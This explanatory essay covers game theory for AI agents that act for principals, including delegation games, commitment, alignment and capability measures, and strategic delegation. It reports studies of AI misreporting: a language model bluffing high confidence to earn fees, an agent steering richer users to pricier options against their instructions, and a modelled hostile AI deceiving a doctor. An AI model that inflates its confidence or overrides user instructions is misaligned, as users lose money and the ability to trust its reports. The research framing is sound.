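# Game theory for AI agents that act for others: delegation, commitment, bargaining, collusion and mechanism design

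## Games, equilibrium and what changes when a player sends an agent

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists use it to analyse auctions, price competition and bargaining. Its standard player is a person, firm or country that knows what it wants, reasons in private and acts for itself. Software now often acts on a player's behalf. An advertiser sets a budget and a target, and a bidding platform decides what to offer for each advertising slot. A person tells a language model what to sell and for how much, and the model haggles with buyers. The advertiser or seller is the principal, the party the system acts for. The system that chooses the actions is the agent, and its mandate is the objective, instructions, limits and parameters the principal gives it.

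People have long sent others to trade and negotiate for them, and economists have theories of this. AI agents differ from human agents in how much the principal can choose about them and how much the other side may be able to find out about them.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for each player at every outcome. A payoff is a number that records how much a player prefers one outcome to another. A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every point at which the player might have to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a strategy as a program of play, which is convenient when the player is a program. Many theorists want the mathematics to cover anything that chooses consistently, including bees and countries, so an AI system can be a player without any claim about its inner life.

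In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is the best response in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating, meaning it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for the column player.

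A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperating drops from 0 to −1. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player could move from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player could raise its payoff from −1 to 0 by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both players would gain 2 by moving together to mutual cooperation. That move would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off.

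A player's security level is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In this game, cooperating guarantees only −1 and defecting guarantees 0. Randomising does not help, since a player who cooperates with probability p expects −p against a defector. The security level is therefore 0, which equals the equilibrium payoff here, though in many other games the equilibrium payoff is higher. The others cannot force a player below its security level, so that level limits what they can threaten.

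Talking is not enough to get the two players to cooperate, because a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs in the table. A player who believes the promise has even more reason to defect and collect 3. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk.

### Backward induction and commitment

When players move in turn, the standard method is backward induction. The analyst goes to the last decision, works out what the player there would do, treats that as settled, and steps back to the decision before it. The computer scientists Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use a well-known example, the trust game. A sender has $10 and can keep it or pass it on. If she passes it on, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver holds $30, of which he can return as much as he likes. At the last step the receiver gains nothing by returning any of it. The sender can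 see that coming, so she keeps her $10 and the receiver gets nothing. Both would have preferred her to send the money and him to return $15. (In laboratories people generally do send and return money, perhaps because they worry about how others will judge them, or simply think it wrong to keep everything.)

Now suppose that before the sender moves, the receiver makes a binding commitment to return $15 if he receives $30. The sender then sends the money, because $15 is more than $10. The receiver gains $15 by giving up an option. He could even have committed to returning only $11 and kept $19, so a player who can commit may both make the gains possible and take most of them.

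This works only if the sender can check the rule. If she cannot, the receiver does better by leaving it out and keeping the $30, so a sender who understands this keeps her $10. A commitment is therefore a restriction on one's later choices that others can observe and rely on.

The content of the commitment also matters. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who commits to cooperating unconditionally gets −1, because the other player will defect. Suppose instead that the players move in turn and the second commits to copying the first. The first mover then gets 2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it cooperates and both get 2. Without that commitment, the second mover would defect after either move, so both would defect, just as they would if they moved simultaneously.

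### Two stages: choosing the agent, then playing

When principals send agents, there are two games, one inside the other. In the agent-choice game, each principal decides which agent to send and with what mandate. The agents then play the delegation game, in which each outcome has a payoff for each principal as well as for each agent. If two principals make choices m₁ and m₂, and their agents then settle on actions a(m₁, m₂), the first principal's payoff in the agent-choice game is u₁(a(m₁, m₂)), where u₁ is that principal's own payoff from the agents' actions.

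An equilibrium among the agents is not necessarily an equilibrium among their principals. The agents are in equilibrium if neither can do better by changing its action while the other's stays fixed. But a principal deviates by changing its agent's mandate, which may change how both agents act.

Suppose both principals in a Prisoner's Dilemma tell their agents to maximise the principals' total payoff. That total is 4 if both agents cooperate, 2 if one defects and 0 if both do, so cooperating is each agent's dominant strategy. Neither agent has a reason to defect, but either principal could raise its own payoff from 2 to 3 by instead sending an agent that maximises only that principal's payoff.

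Principals can also make a mistake by giving their agents their true aims, as Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) show in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*. They consider users who enter their parameters into learning agents, which then play the same game many times. The agents minimise regret, meaning they adjust until no single fixed action would have done noticeably better in hindsight.

In one of their examples, two firms choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs either firm 1/2. If both firms report that cost truthfully, their agents' average output settles at 1/6 each, the price is 2/3 and each firm earns 1/36. If the first firm instead reports a cost of 3/8, its agent produces 1/4 and the rival's agent cuts back to 1/8. The price falls to 5/8, but the first firm earns more, 1/32 at its true cost. The firm gains because it foresees how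 the rival's agent will react. Its own agent takes the rival's output as given, so it would not have raised output this way if it had been given the true cost.

The rival can do the same. In the equilibrium of the agent-choice game, each firm reports 2/5, produces 1/5 and earns only 1/50. If each firm can report only the truth or 2/5, the profits in thousandths are as follows.

| | Firm 2 reports 1/2 (true) | Firm 2 reports 2/5 |
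|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 reports 1/2 (true)** | 27.8, 27.8 | 17.8, 31.1 |
| **Firm 1 reports 2/5** | 31.1, 17.8 | 20.0, 20.0 |

The payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with honesty towards one's own agent corresponding to cooperation. Customers benefit because the price falls from 2/3 to 3/5. In other games, misreporting can benefit both principals. Kolumbus and Nisan also construct a two-by-two game in which truthful reports give one principal a payoff of 2, while misreports by both bring their payoffs close to 3 and 4.

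Principals often choose a ready-made model instead of reporting a number. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) also treats that choice as a game. Two principals each choose one of the available models, and a table of predicted payoffs for every pairing is used to find the Nash equilibria. A new release adds a row and a column to the table, which can change the equilibrium.

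Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some idea of what such a table might contain. The company interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, gave each an agent with written instructions based on their answers, and let the agents trade. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without going back to a human for approval. In parallel runs, the company assigned some people a stronger model and others a weaker one. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market with a median price of $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once the company controlled for asking prices. So the agent mattered more than that part of the mandate, at least among colleagues in a friendly market. However, the participants did not choose their models, and they rated deals by either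 model as equally fair. Principals who cannot tell a good agent from a poor one will not choose between them as the theory assumes.

### Five assumptions that AI agents can break

The player in textbook game theory has fixed preferences, private reasoning and little ability to make binding commitments. It has no copies, and it decides for only one party. Each of these assumptions can fail when the player is an AI agent.

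Economists usually take preferences as given, but Conitzer (2019) points out in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that whoever builds an AI system has to choose its preferences. A carmaker, for example, must decide how much weight a self-driving car gives to its own passengers compared with everyone else on the road. Conitzer cites an argument that people would be unlikely to buy a car that did not put its occupants first, so cars that do might save more lives overall because more people would adopt the safer technology. The carmaker would then be choosing the car's preferences partly to increase sales. In games against other agents, the choice can also be strategic, which is the subject of the theory of strategic delegation.

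A player's reasoning is less likely to be private when the player is software. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each with $10,000 left to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. If both give locally, each fund gets 30,000 units. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000, but a fund that gives locally while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. But if AI systems manage the funds and their code is open, perhaps because donors insist on it, each system can make its gift depend on the other's code. Cooperation can then become a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium among programs that can read one another before acting. Open code may still be unintelligible, since nobody can yet read a large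 neural network the way they would read a few lines of code.

Human players find it hard to commit to a strategy, but Conitzer thinks the designer of an algorithm has a strong form of commitment power. Deployed security software already relies on this power, computing the best randomised plan to commit to instead of a Nash equilibrium. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people acted more fairly in bargaining games when they played through a programmed agent, and others in which delegation raised contributions to a public good. The suggested reason is that someone who has programmed an agent cannot change course in the heat of the game. But the other side has no reason to trust the agent's mandate if the principal can secretly rewrite it partway through.

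Humans rarely face copies of themselves, but two self-driving cars of the same make may well meet on a narrow road. Suppose each can drive aggressively or defensively, with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both run the same algorithm and see the same situation, they will make the same choice, so they get 2 each if they drive defensively and 0 each if they drive aggressively. Philosophers have argued since 1969 over whether a car in this position should drive defensively for its own owner's sake. On the standard view it should not, because its choice does not cause the other car's choice and aggression still dominates. The opposing view is that it should, because a car that drives defensively can expect its copy to do the same. The manufacturer can choose defensive driving without settling this question, because it writes one program for both cars and 2 each is better than 0 each.

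The last assumption is that each party has its own decision-maker, which is already not always true in online advertising. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) describe how advertisers hand their bidding to platforms that may handle hundreds of billions of auctions a day. Most of the buying passes through a few platforms, and one platform may bid for several advertisers who want the same slot. A single strategic player then chooses all of those bids, which is different from having separate bidders that happen to think alike. Shaki and colleagues prove that in a game played once, shared guidance can change the equilibria only if some provider guides more than one role in the same encounter, as a platform does when it bids for two clients in one auction.

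### How far the standard models fit

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a chapter for a handbook on the economics of AI, Hadfield and Koh (2025) accept that the standard models partly fit AI agents. Developers build AI agents to achieve objectives with the actions and information available, and economists describe the agents in their models in much the same way. In some experiments, language models also choose as if they were maximising expected utility, the textbook account of rational choice under risk.

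Hadfield and Koh first doubt that anyone can be sure what an AI system optimises, because a developer cannot write down a complete reward for it, just as a firm cannot write a contract that covers every contingency. They mention a model that developers had fine-tuned to write insecure code, which then also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. Other work questions whether language models have stable preferences at all. Even small departures from textbook behaviour can be magnified in equilibrium, since each agent responds to the others. Hadfield and Koh also note that a designer can decide what an agent forgets. Ignorance is sometimes an advantage in a game, but most existing theory assumes that players remember everything they once knew.

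An earlier proposal, *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024), kept closer to the usual framework. It gave each human player an AI consultant with its own information and with preferences that might differ from the user's. The consultant's payoff depended on the conversation and the facts of the case, not on the user's outcome. An assistant rewarded for seeming helpful could therefore give advice that was accurate but so one-sided that a rational user gained nothing from it. The user could still veto every action that mattered, whereas Anthropic's traders acted without such a veto. Without it, any difference between the agent's aims and the principal's directly affects how the game is played.

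## Delegation games: agents whose aims or skill differ from their principals'

An agent can fail its principal because it has different aims or because it plays badly. Several agents can also serve their principals faithfully and still reach an outcome that is bad for all the principals. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) defines measures of these failures and proves a limit on how much they can harm the principals.

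They write a delegation game as (S, u, û). S is the set of strategy combinations open to the agents, u gives each agent's payoff from each combination, and û gives each principal's. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act.

### Two cars and two routes

In the main example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car's payoff is 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront. If both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The passengers are the principals, and their payoffs differ from the cars'.

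| Car 1, car 2 | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Taking the motorway is the dominant strategy for each car, so both take it. The passengers then get 2 and 3, an average of 2.5. They would have averaged 5 if the first car had taken the beachfront.

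Better cooperation between the cars would not reliably fix this. If they split up, their total payoff rises from 6 to 8 whichever car takes the beachfront, but the passengers' total is 10 if the first car takes it and 6 if the second does. Giving each car its own passenger's payoffs would not reliably fix it either. The passengers' best outcome then becomes an equilibrium, but so does the outcome in which the first car takes the motorway and the second the beachfront. Each passenger gets 3 there, and neither would gain if only their own car switched.

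### Four measures

Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. The raw numbers are not comparable, because doubling all of a player's payoffs or adding 10 to them leaves its preferences unchanged. Sourbut and colleagues therefore subtract a central value from each player's payoffs and divide the result by its overall size, m. If v̂ᵢ and vᵢ are the rescaled payoffs of principal i and its agent, individual alignment is

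IAᵢ = 1 − ½ m(v̂ᵢ − vᵢ).

It equals 1 when the two have identical preferences and 0 when they have opposite ones. For the cars, take the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoff as the centre, and the largest absolute value as the size. In the order of the table, the first car's payoffs become 0, 1, −1/3 and −1, and its passenger's become −1, 0, 1 and 0. The biggest gap is 4/3, so the first car's alignment is 1/3. The second car's is 5/6. (The full definition needs a different measure of size, such as ordinary Euclidean length. With the simpler one, preferences that are not exactly opposite can also score 0.)

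Individual capability is the share of the available payoff that an agent obtains, given what the others do. If agent i falls short of its best-response payoff by a fraction εᵢ of the gap between its best and worst possible payoffs, then ICᵢ = 1 − εᵢ. When the second car is on the motorway, the first can get 3 or 2, so an average of 2.9 gives it a capability of 0.9. Capability is measured against the agent's own payoffs, so an agent can be highly capable at pursuing the wrong aim.

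Collective alignment measures how far the agents want the same things as one another. Let g be the sum of the agents' centred payoffs divided by the sum of their sizes, which stands for the interest of the group. Then

CA = 1 − Σᵢ (mᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼ) · m(g − vᵢ),

so agents with stronger preferences count for more. For the cars, g is 0, 1/3, 1/3 and −1. Each car's rescaled payoffs differ from it by at most 2/3, which makes their collective alignment 1/3.

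Collective capability builds on the price of anarchy, a standard measure of how much players lose by each pursuing their own interest. It is usually the ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium, but Sourbut and colleagues use the difference. Welfare here means the average payoff. The cars can achieve w* = 4 but get w₀ = 3 in equilibrium, so their price of anarchy is 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 2 − 0 = 2, whereas the ratio would require dividing by zero.

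Agents with collective capability CC achieve welfare of at least w_ε + CC(w* − w₀). Here w_ε is the worst welfare they can reach when each plays within its error εᵢ of a best response, and it equals w₀ if they make no errors. Two error-free cars with a collective capability of 1/2 would average at least 3.5. The bound is the same whether agents cooperate by talking, making commitments or following a norm.

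### How much the principals can lose

Let ŵ* be the best average payoff the principals could get and ŵ the one they do get. Theorem 1 is the bound

ŵ* − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r*[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R,

where n is the number of principals, m̂ᵢ is the size of principal i's payoffs, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures size. The sum containing 1 − IAᵢ is the possible loss from misaligned agents, and it gives more weight to principals with more at stake. The difference w₀ − w_ε is what the agents lose through their own errors. The product (1 − CC)(w* − w₀) is the part of the price of anarchy that they fail to avoid.

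The factor r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units. The proper rate for each pair is m̂ᵢ/mᵢ, and r* lies between the lowest and highest of these rates. R corrects for the differences between the rates. It is zero if all the rates are equal, or if the agents all have the same preferences and r* is suitably chosen.

For the cars, K is 1 and the rates are 1/3 and 1. With r* = 2/3, misalignment contributes 7/3 to the bound, errors contribute nothing, failed cooperation contributes 2/3 and R contributes another 2/3, for a total of about 3.67. The passengers' actual loss is 2.5, and their loss under the worst outcome in the table would be 3.5, so the bound doesn't exclude any outcome in the table. The theorem is more useful for identifying what the loss depends on than for predicting its size.

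Collective alignment (CA) also bounds the gap between w* and ideal welfare, the welfare if every player got its favourite outcome at once. The gap is at most (K Σᵢ mᵢ / n)(1 − CA). For the cars, ideal welfare would be 6 each and w* is 4, so the gap is 2, which equals the bound.

### Good agents and bad outcomes

Principals can do badly even when they control their agents perfectly. If two principals in a Prisoner's Dilemma send agents that share their preferences and never make a mistake, both agents defect. Each principal gets 0 instead of the 2 that mutual cooperation would give, a loss of half the range between the worst payoff, −1, and the best, 3. If mutual cooperation instead gives 2.96 and mutual defection gives −0.96, defecting still dominates, but each principal loses 3.92, or 98% of the range. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%.

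This can happen even when the agents' interests are almost the same. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with the Traveller's Dilemma. In the usual version, two travellers have lost identical luggage, and each claims between $2 and $100. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, then adds $2 for the traveller who made it and takes $2 from the other. If both claim $100, either can get $101 by claiming $99. The other then does better by claiming $98, and the undercutting continues until both claim $2, which is the only equilibrium.

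The travellers' payoffs never differ by more than $4, and their collective alignment, calculated as for the cars, is 0.96. Yet the travellers lose 97% of the range of payoffs. With a maximum claim of $1,000, collective alignment rises to 0.996 and the loss to 99.7%.

Small errors can be just as costly. The table below gives one player's payoffs in a symmetric game with three actions.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
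|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is dominant, and two perfect players get 100 each. Suppose both play B instead, and each gets 0.99. Given that the other plays B, each could get between 0 and 1, so each has a capability of 0.99. Both still fall far short of 100 because each agent's error removes most of what the other could have gained. In many games, the loss is less severe. If every near-equilibrium lies close to a true equilibrium, small errors cause only small losses.

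Agents with perfect scores on control and collective capability may still not give their principals the highest total payoff. They maximise their own total, which can differ from the principals' total if the agents' payoffs are on a different scale. Suppose one option gives two principals 6 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 3. The first agent has the same payoffs as its principal, and the second has its principal's payoffs multiplied by three. Both are perfectly aligned, since multiplying by three doesn't change preferences. But the agents' totals are 9 and 11, so they choose the second option, and the principals get a total of 5 instead of 7.

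The result is still on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no principal can gain without another losing. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect alignment and capability guarantee only this. Reaching the principals' highest total payoff also requires the agents' payoffs to give each principal the same relative weight as the principals' own payoffs do. Otherwise, the agents' weights determine which principals get more.

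### Simulations, and measuring real agents

Sourbut and colleagues also generated random delegation games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure in steps while holding the others at 0.9, and drew 25 games at each step. In each game they found the outcomes that agents with those capabilities could reach and recorded the principals' average payoff, which rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to coordination being easy in small games. The general pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, though the bounds were looser. Random payoffs probably rarely produce a trap like the Traveller's Dilemma, so these averages may be too optimistic for markets and negotiations where such traps are common.

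To test whether these quantities can be measured in practice, they sampled outcomes from 100 random games and tried to estimate all four. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because an observer who sees the payoffs at enough outcomes can compare them directly. Capability depends on what an agent could have achieved instead, and agents of fixed skill may never produce those outcomes. The observer also has to watch the agents both alone and together, since an agent that plays well alone may cooperate badly. Even then, the method gives only upper limits on capability.

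But the samples included the agents' payoffs as well as the principals'. Nobody has a list of a language model's payoffs, and Hadfield and Koh doubt that anyone can be sure what such a system optimises. Alignment may therefore be harder to measure in practice than these simulations suggest.

The model also cannot represent some common arrangements, such as a platform that serves several clients or an agent that hires other agents, because it pairs each principal with exactly one agent. The principals cannot step in during play, and Sourbut and colleagues do not study principals who choose a mandate to influence a rival's agent.

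### Whether to delegate at all

A principal must often decide whether to use an agent without knowing how well aligned it is. What the principal tells the agent can make a misaligned agent more harmful. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses the term *adversarial delegation* for one such case, in which a personal AI agent recommends more expensive options to users it infers are rich, even if they have told it not to. The definition compares only the average prices recommended to richer and poorer users, so it applies whether or not the agent has any intentions.

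In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) work out how much information to give an AI that is either fully aligned or wants to do as much harm as possible. Suppose a doctor knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Her payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for not treating. With no further information, she treats nobody and gets 0.

She could instead give the AI an attribute that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and ask how it relates to their need for treatment. In the best case, the smaller group is exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this truthfully, and she gets 0.4. But a hostile AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. She can't detect the lie, because two thirds of 60% is the 40% she already knew about. She then treats the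 whole larger group, none of whom need it, and gets −0.6.

A safer choice is an attribute that singles out slightly less than 20% of the patients. The best and worst results are then about 0.2 and −0.2. The AI cannot persuade her to treat all the other patients, because at least half of them would have to need treatment, which is more than 40% of all patients.

If q is the probability that the AI is hostile, the expected payoffs are 0.4 − q for the full attribute, about 0.2 − 0.4q for the small group, and 0 for no information. She should give the full attribute if q is below 1/3, the small group if q is between 1/3 and 1/2, and nothing if q is above 1/2. When fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, she no longer needs the small group and switches directly from the full attribute to nothing at q = 1/2. These figures assume that the attribute is as useful as possible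 if the AI is aligned and as damaging as possible if it is hostile.

Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment open. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) address it in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, and their answer depends on how much the principal delegates. They prove that if she is willing to delegate every possible decision, then learning what the agent believes and wants would make her preferences between any two options match the agent's. If she still disagreed about one pair, there would be a possible decision in which only that disagreement mattered, and she would not want to delegate it. The proof needs a rich enough set of possible decisions, so it doesn't apply to an agent with a narrow job.

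For a narrow job, the agent's better information can make up for different aims, but it does not always. In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it and take what is inside or leave it and get 0. If she decides for herself, she opens it and expects 2. If Bob decides for her, he first learns one value that is not in the box. She could expect 2.33 if he shared her aims. But opening the box also gives Bob a private bonus of 4 or a private cost of 3, with equal probability, and this distorts his choices. Alice's expected payoff falls to 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

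In another example the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice expects to lose $12.50 by opening it, so she leaves it closed and gets nothing. Bob again rules out one wrong value, but he weighs gains and losses by their square roots, so losing $400 counts as −20 and gaining $225 as 15. He therefore opens the box more often than Alice would want. She still gains $22.92 on average by delegating, compared with $29.17 if he shared her aims, so she could pay him any flat fee below $22.92 and still benefit.

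An agent may also have access to better opportunities than its principal, which Herrmann and colleagues call reach. Suppose Alice is equally likely to face each of three boxes, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67, and can choose whether to open the one she faces. She expects 0.67, since she leaves the bad box shut. Bob thinks as she does but may also face two boxes worth 2.5 and 5. If all five are equally likely, delegating to him is worth 1.90. Reach can also make things worse, for instance if an agent can enter high-stakes negotiations that its principal would never have started. Alice could learn from experience whether Bob is worth using, but trial and error is a poor method when one mistake would be very harmful.

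### Agents that overstate their confidence

Principals may ask an agent how likely it is to succeed. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study what happens when the agent earns a fee each time its answer persuades someone to use it. A user can do a task herself and be certain of success, or pay an agent that may fail. If success is worth 10, her own effort costs 4 and the fee is 1, she should delegate only when the agent's chance of success is at least 70%.

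The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports one or the other. Some agents always report honestly, while strategic ones maximise their fees over two rounds. The user doesn't know which kind she has or how able it is, and she must delegate to see whether it succeeds.

Honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium. If the user expected honest reports, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck. An agent facing a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

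How often an agent bluffs depends on how much it values its next fee. Suppose a hard task has a 20% chance of success, and the agent keeps its reputation only if it succeeds. Bluffing then earns a fee now but loses the next one with probability 0.8. If the agent gives the present a weight of δ and the future a weight of 1 − δ, it always bluffs when δ > 0.8(1 − δ), that is, when δ is above about 0.44. Below that, it bluffs only some of the time. If its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it always bluffs.

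An agent may even report a low chance of success when its chance is high. This can benefit the agent only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one, which requires her to believe that fewer than half of agents are honest.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told the model its true chance of success, so any false report was a response to the incentives rather than a misjudgement. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and time preferences, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It bluffed less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. The experiment used a calculated rule in place of a human user, so it doesn't show how people would respond.

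The model also exaggerated on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances of answering correctly. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 73%. Inside the game, the gap between the two grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its reports also became less informative, as the difference in confidence between questions it got right and those it got wrong fell from 29 points to 14.

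Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed reports like those measured in the simpler experiment would lose 68% of the possible gains from delegation. If she knew exactly how the agent misreported, she could recover less than a third of that loss. She could not recover the rest because the agent gives the same report for many tasks it will probably complete and many it will probably fail, so she cannot tell them apart.

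## Choosing an agent's objective as a commitment

A principal can also benefit from an agent whose aims differ from its own. A buyer who badly wants a house might send an agent who loses his fee if he pays more than $300,000. A seller who knows this has a reason to accept less than the buyer would have paid. Economists call this strategic delegation. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, trace the idea back at least to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work on binding public contracts with third parties. John Vickers applied it to firms in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987) found that the owners of competing firms have a strategic reason to reward their managers for something other than maximising profit.

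### Competing on quantity

Kolumbus and Nisan's example of two firms that choose how much to produce is based on the Cournot model. Suppose the price minus the cost of a unit is 1 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the firms' outputs. Firm 1's profit is then q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂). For any given q₂, this is highest when q₁ = (1 − q₂)/2. Firm 2's best response has the same form, so both firms are choosing their best response only when each produces 1/3. Each then earns 1/3 per unit, for a profit of 1/9.

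Now suppose each firm sends an agent that maximises profit plus a bonus of s for each unit sold. (An agent that believes costs are lower by s would act in the same way.) Agent 1's best response becomes (1 + s₁ − q₂)/2, and the equilibrium outputs are

q₁ = (1 + 2s₁ − s₂)/3 and q₂ = (1 + 2s₂ − s₁)/3.

A larger bonus for agent 1 raises firm 1's output and lowers firm 2's. The bonus changes what the agent wants but not what the firm earns, since a firm with a human manager can recover the money through a lower salary. Firm 1's profit is therefore

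π₁ = (1 + 2s₁ − s₂)(1 − s₁ − s₂)/9,

which is highest when s₁ = (1 − s₂)/4. If firm 2 offers no bonus, firm 1 should offer 1/4. If both choose their bonuses this way, each offers 1/5.

| | Outputs | Price minus cost | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither offers a bonus** | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9, 1/9 |
| **Only firm 1 does** | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8, 1/16 |
| **Both do** | 2/5, 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/25, 2/25 |

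When only firm 1 offers a bonus, it earns what it would if it chose its output first and firm 2 then responded, which economists call the Stackelberg outcome. But each firm gains by offering some bonus whenever its rival's bonus is below 1, so both offer one and both earn less than 1/9. Misreporting costs has the same effect in Kolumbus and Nisan's example, where the outputs are half as large and the profits a quarter as large. Fershtman and Judd found that owners depart less from profit maximisation when they are uncertain about costs, and more when the two firms' costs are correlated.

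### Competing on price

The effect reverses when firms choose prices. Suppose two firms make similar products at no cost, and firm 1 sells 1 − p₁ + p₂/2 units, where p₁ is its own price and p₂ is its rival's. Firm 2's demand is symmetric. Firm 1's best response is to charge 1/2 + p₂/4, so it charges more when its rival does. Without delegation, both firms charge 2/3 and earn 0.444.

Each firm wants its rival to charge more, and can achieve this by using an agent that is less aggressive than the firm itself. If only firm 1 tells its agent that a unit costs 0.09, its agent charges 0.714 and the rival's agent raises its price to 0.679. Firm 1's profit rises slightly to 0.446, while the rival, which undercuts it, earns 0.460. If both firms choose their reports strategically, each reports a cost of 1/11, charges 0.727 and earns 0.463. In a cartel, each firm would charge 1 and earn 0.5.

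Sklivas concluded that delegation moves firms closer to perfect competition when they compete on quantity, and closer to collusion when they compete on price. Delegation therefore helps customers in the first case and hurts them in the second. A principal also has to know how its rival will react before it can tell which way to distort its agent's aims.

### What the other side has to see

These calculations assume that each agent knows the other's mandate. Suppose firm 1's mandate is secret, and firm 2 produces only 1/4 because it expects firm 1's agent to have the bonus of 1/4. If firm 1 dropped the bonus, its agent would produce 3/8 instead of 1/2, and the firm's profit would rise from 0.125 to 0.141. Firm 2 can foresee this, so it has no reason to limit its output to 1/4. The only outcome in which each firm correctly predicts the other is the original one, with outputs of 1/3.

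Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed more generally that hidden contracts lead to the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as no delegation under two conditions. Everyone must know that some contract solves the ordinary problems of motivating an agent, and that the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. For example, a firm may need a contract term that protects a cautious manager from risk, which can change how the manager competes. Rivals who know that the firm needs this term anyway can count on it without seeing it.

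Observable contracts can do much more, including supporting cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each principal publicly commits either to telling its agent to maximise the principal's payoff or to rewarding the agent only for making the same choice as the other agent. If both principals reward matching, their agents can both cooperate and earn them 2 each. A principal who switches to a payoff-maximising agent gets 0, because that agent defects and the matching agent does too. Two matching agents could also both defect, so cooperation is possible but not certain.

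Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, prove the stronger result that when contracts are common knowledge, every Pareto-optimal outcome of a game can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies remain an equilibrium from every later stage onwards, which excludes empty threats.

### Hidden contracts that still commit

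Koçkesen and Ok study a situation between these extremes, in which the other side can see that a principal has hired an agent but cannot see the contract. In their example, a proposer makes a low or a high offer. If the responder accepts, a low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and a high offer reverses these amounts. If she refuses, both get nothing. By backward induction, the proposer makes the low offer and the responder accepts.

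The responder can hire an agent at a total cost of, say, $1. A tough contract pays the agent for refusing low offers and accepting high ones, while a weak contract pays it for accepting either. If the proposer can read a tough contract, he makes the high offer and the responder keeps $4. If he knows only that she has an agent, a high offer earns him $1 for certain, while a low one earns him $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough. He should make the high offer if he thinks the contract is at least 80% likely to be tough.

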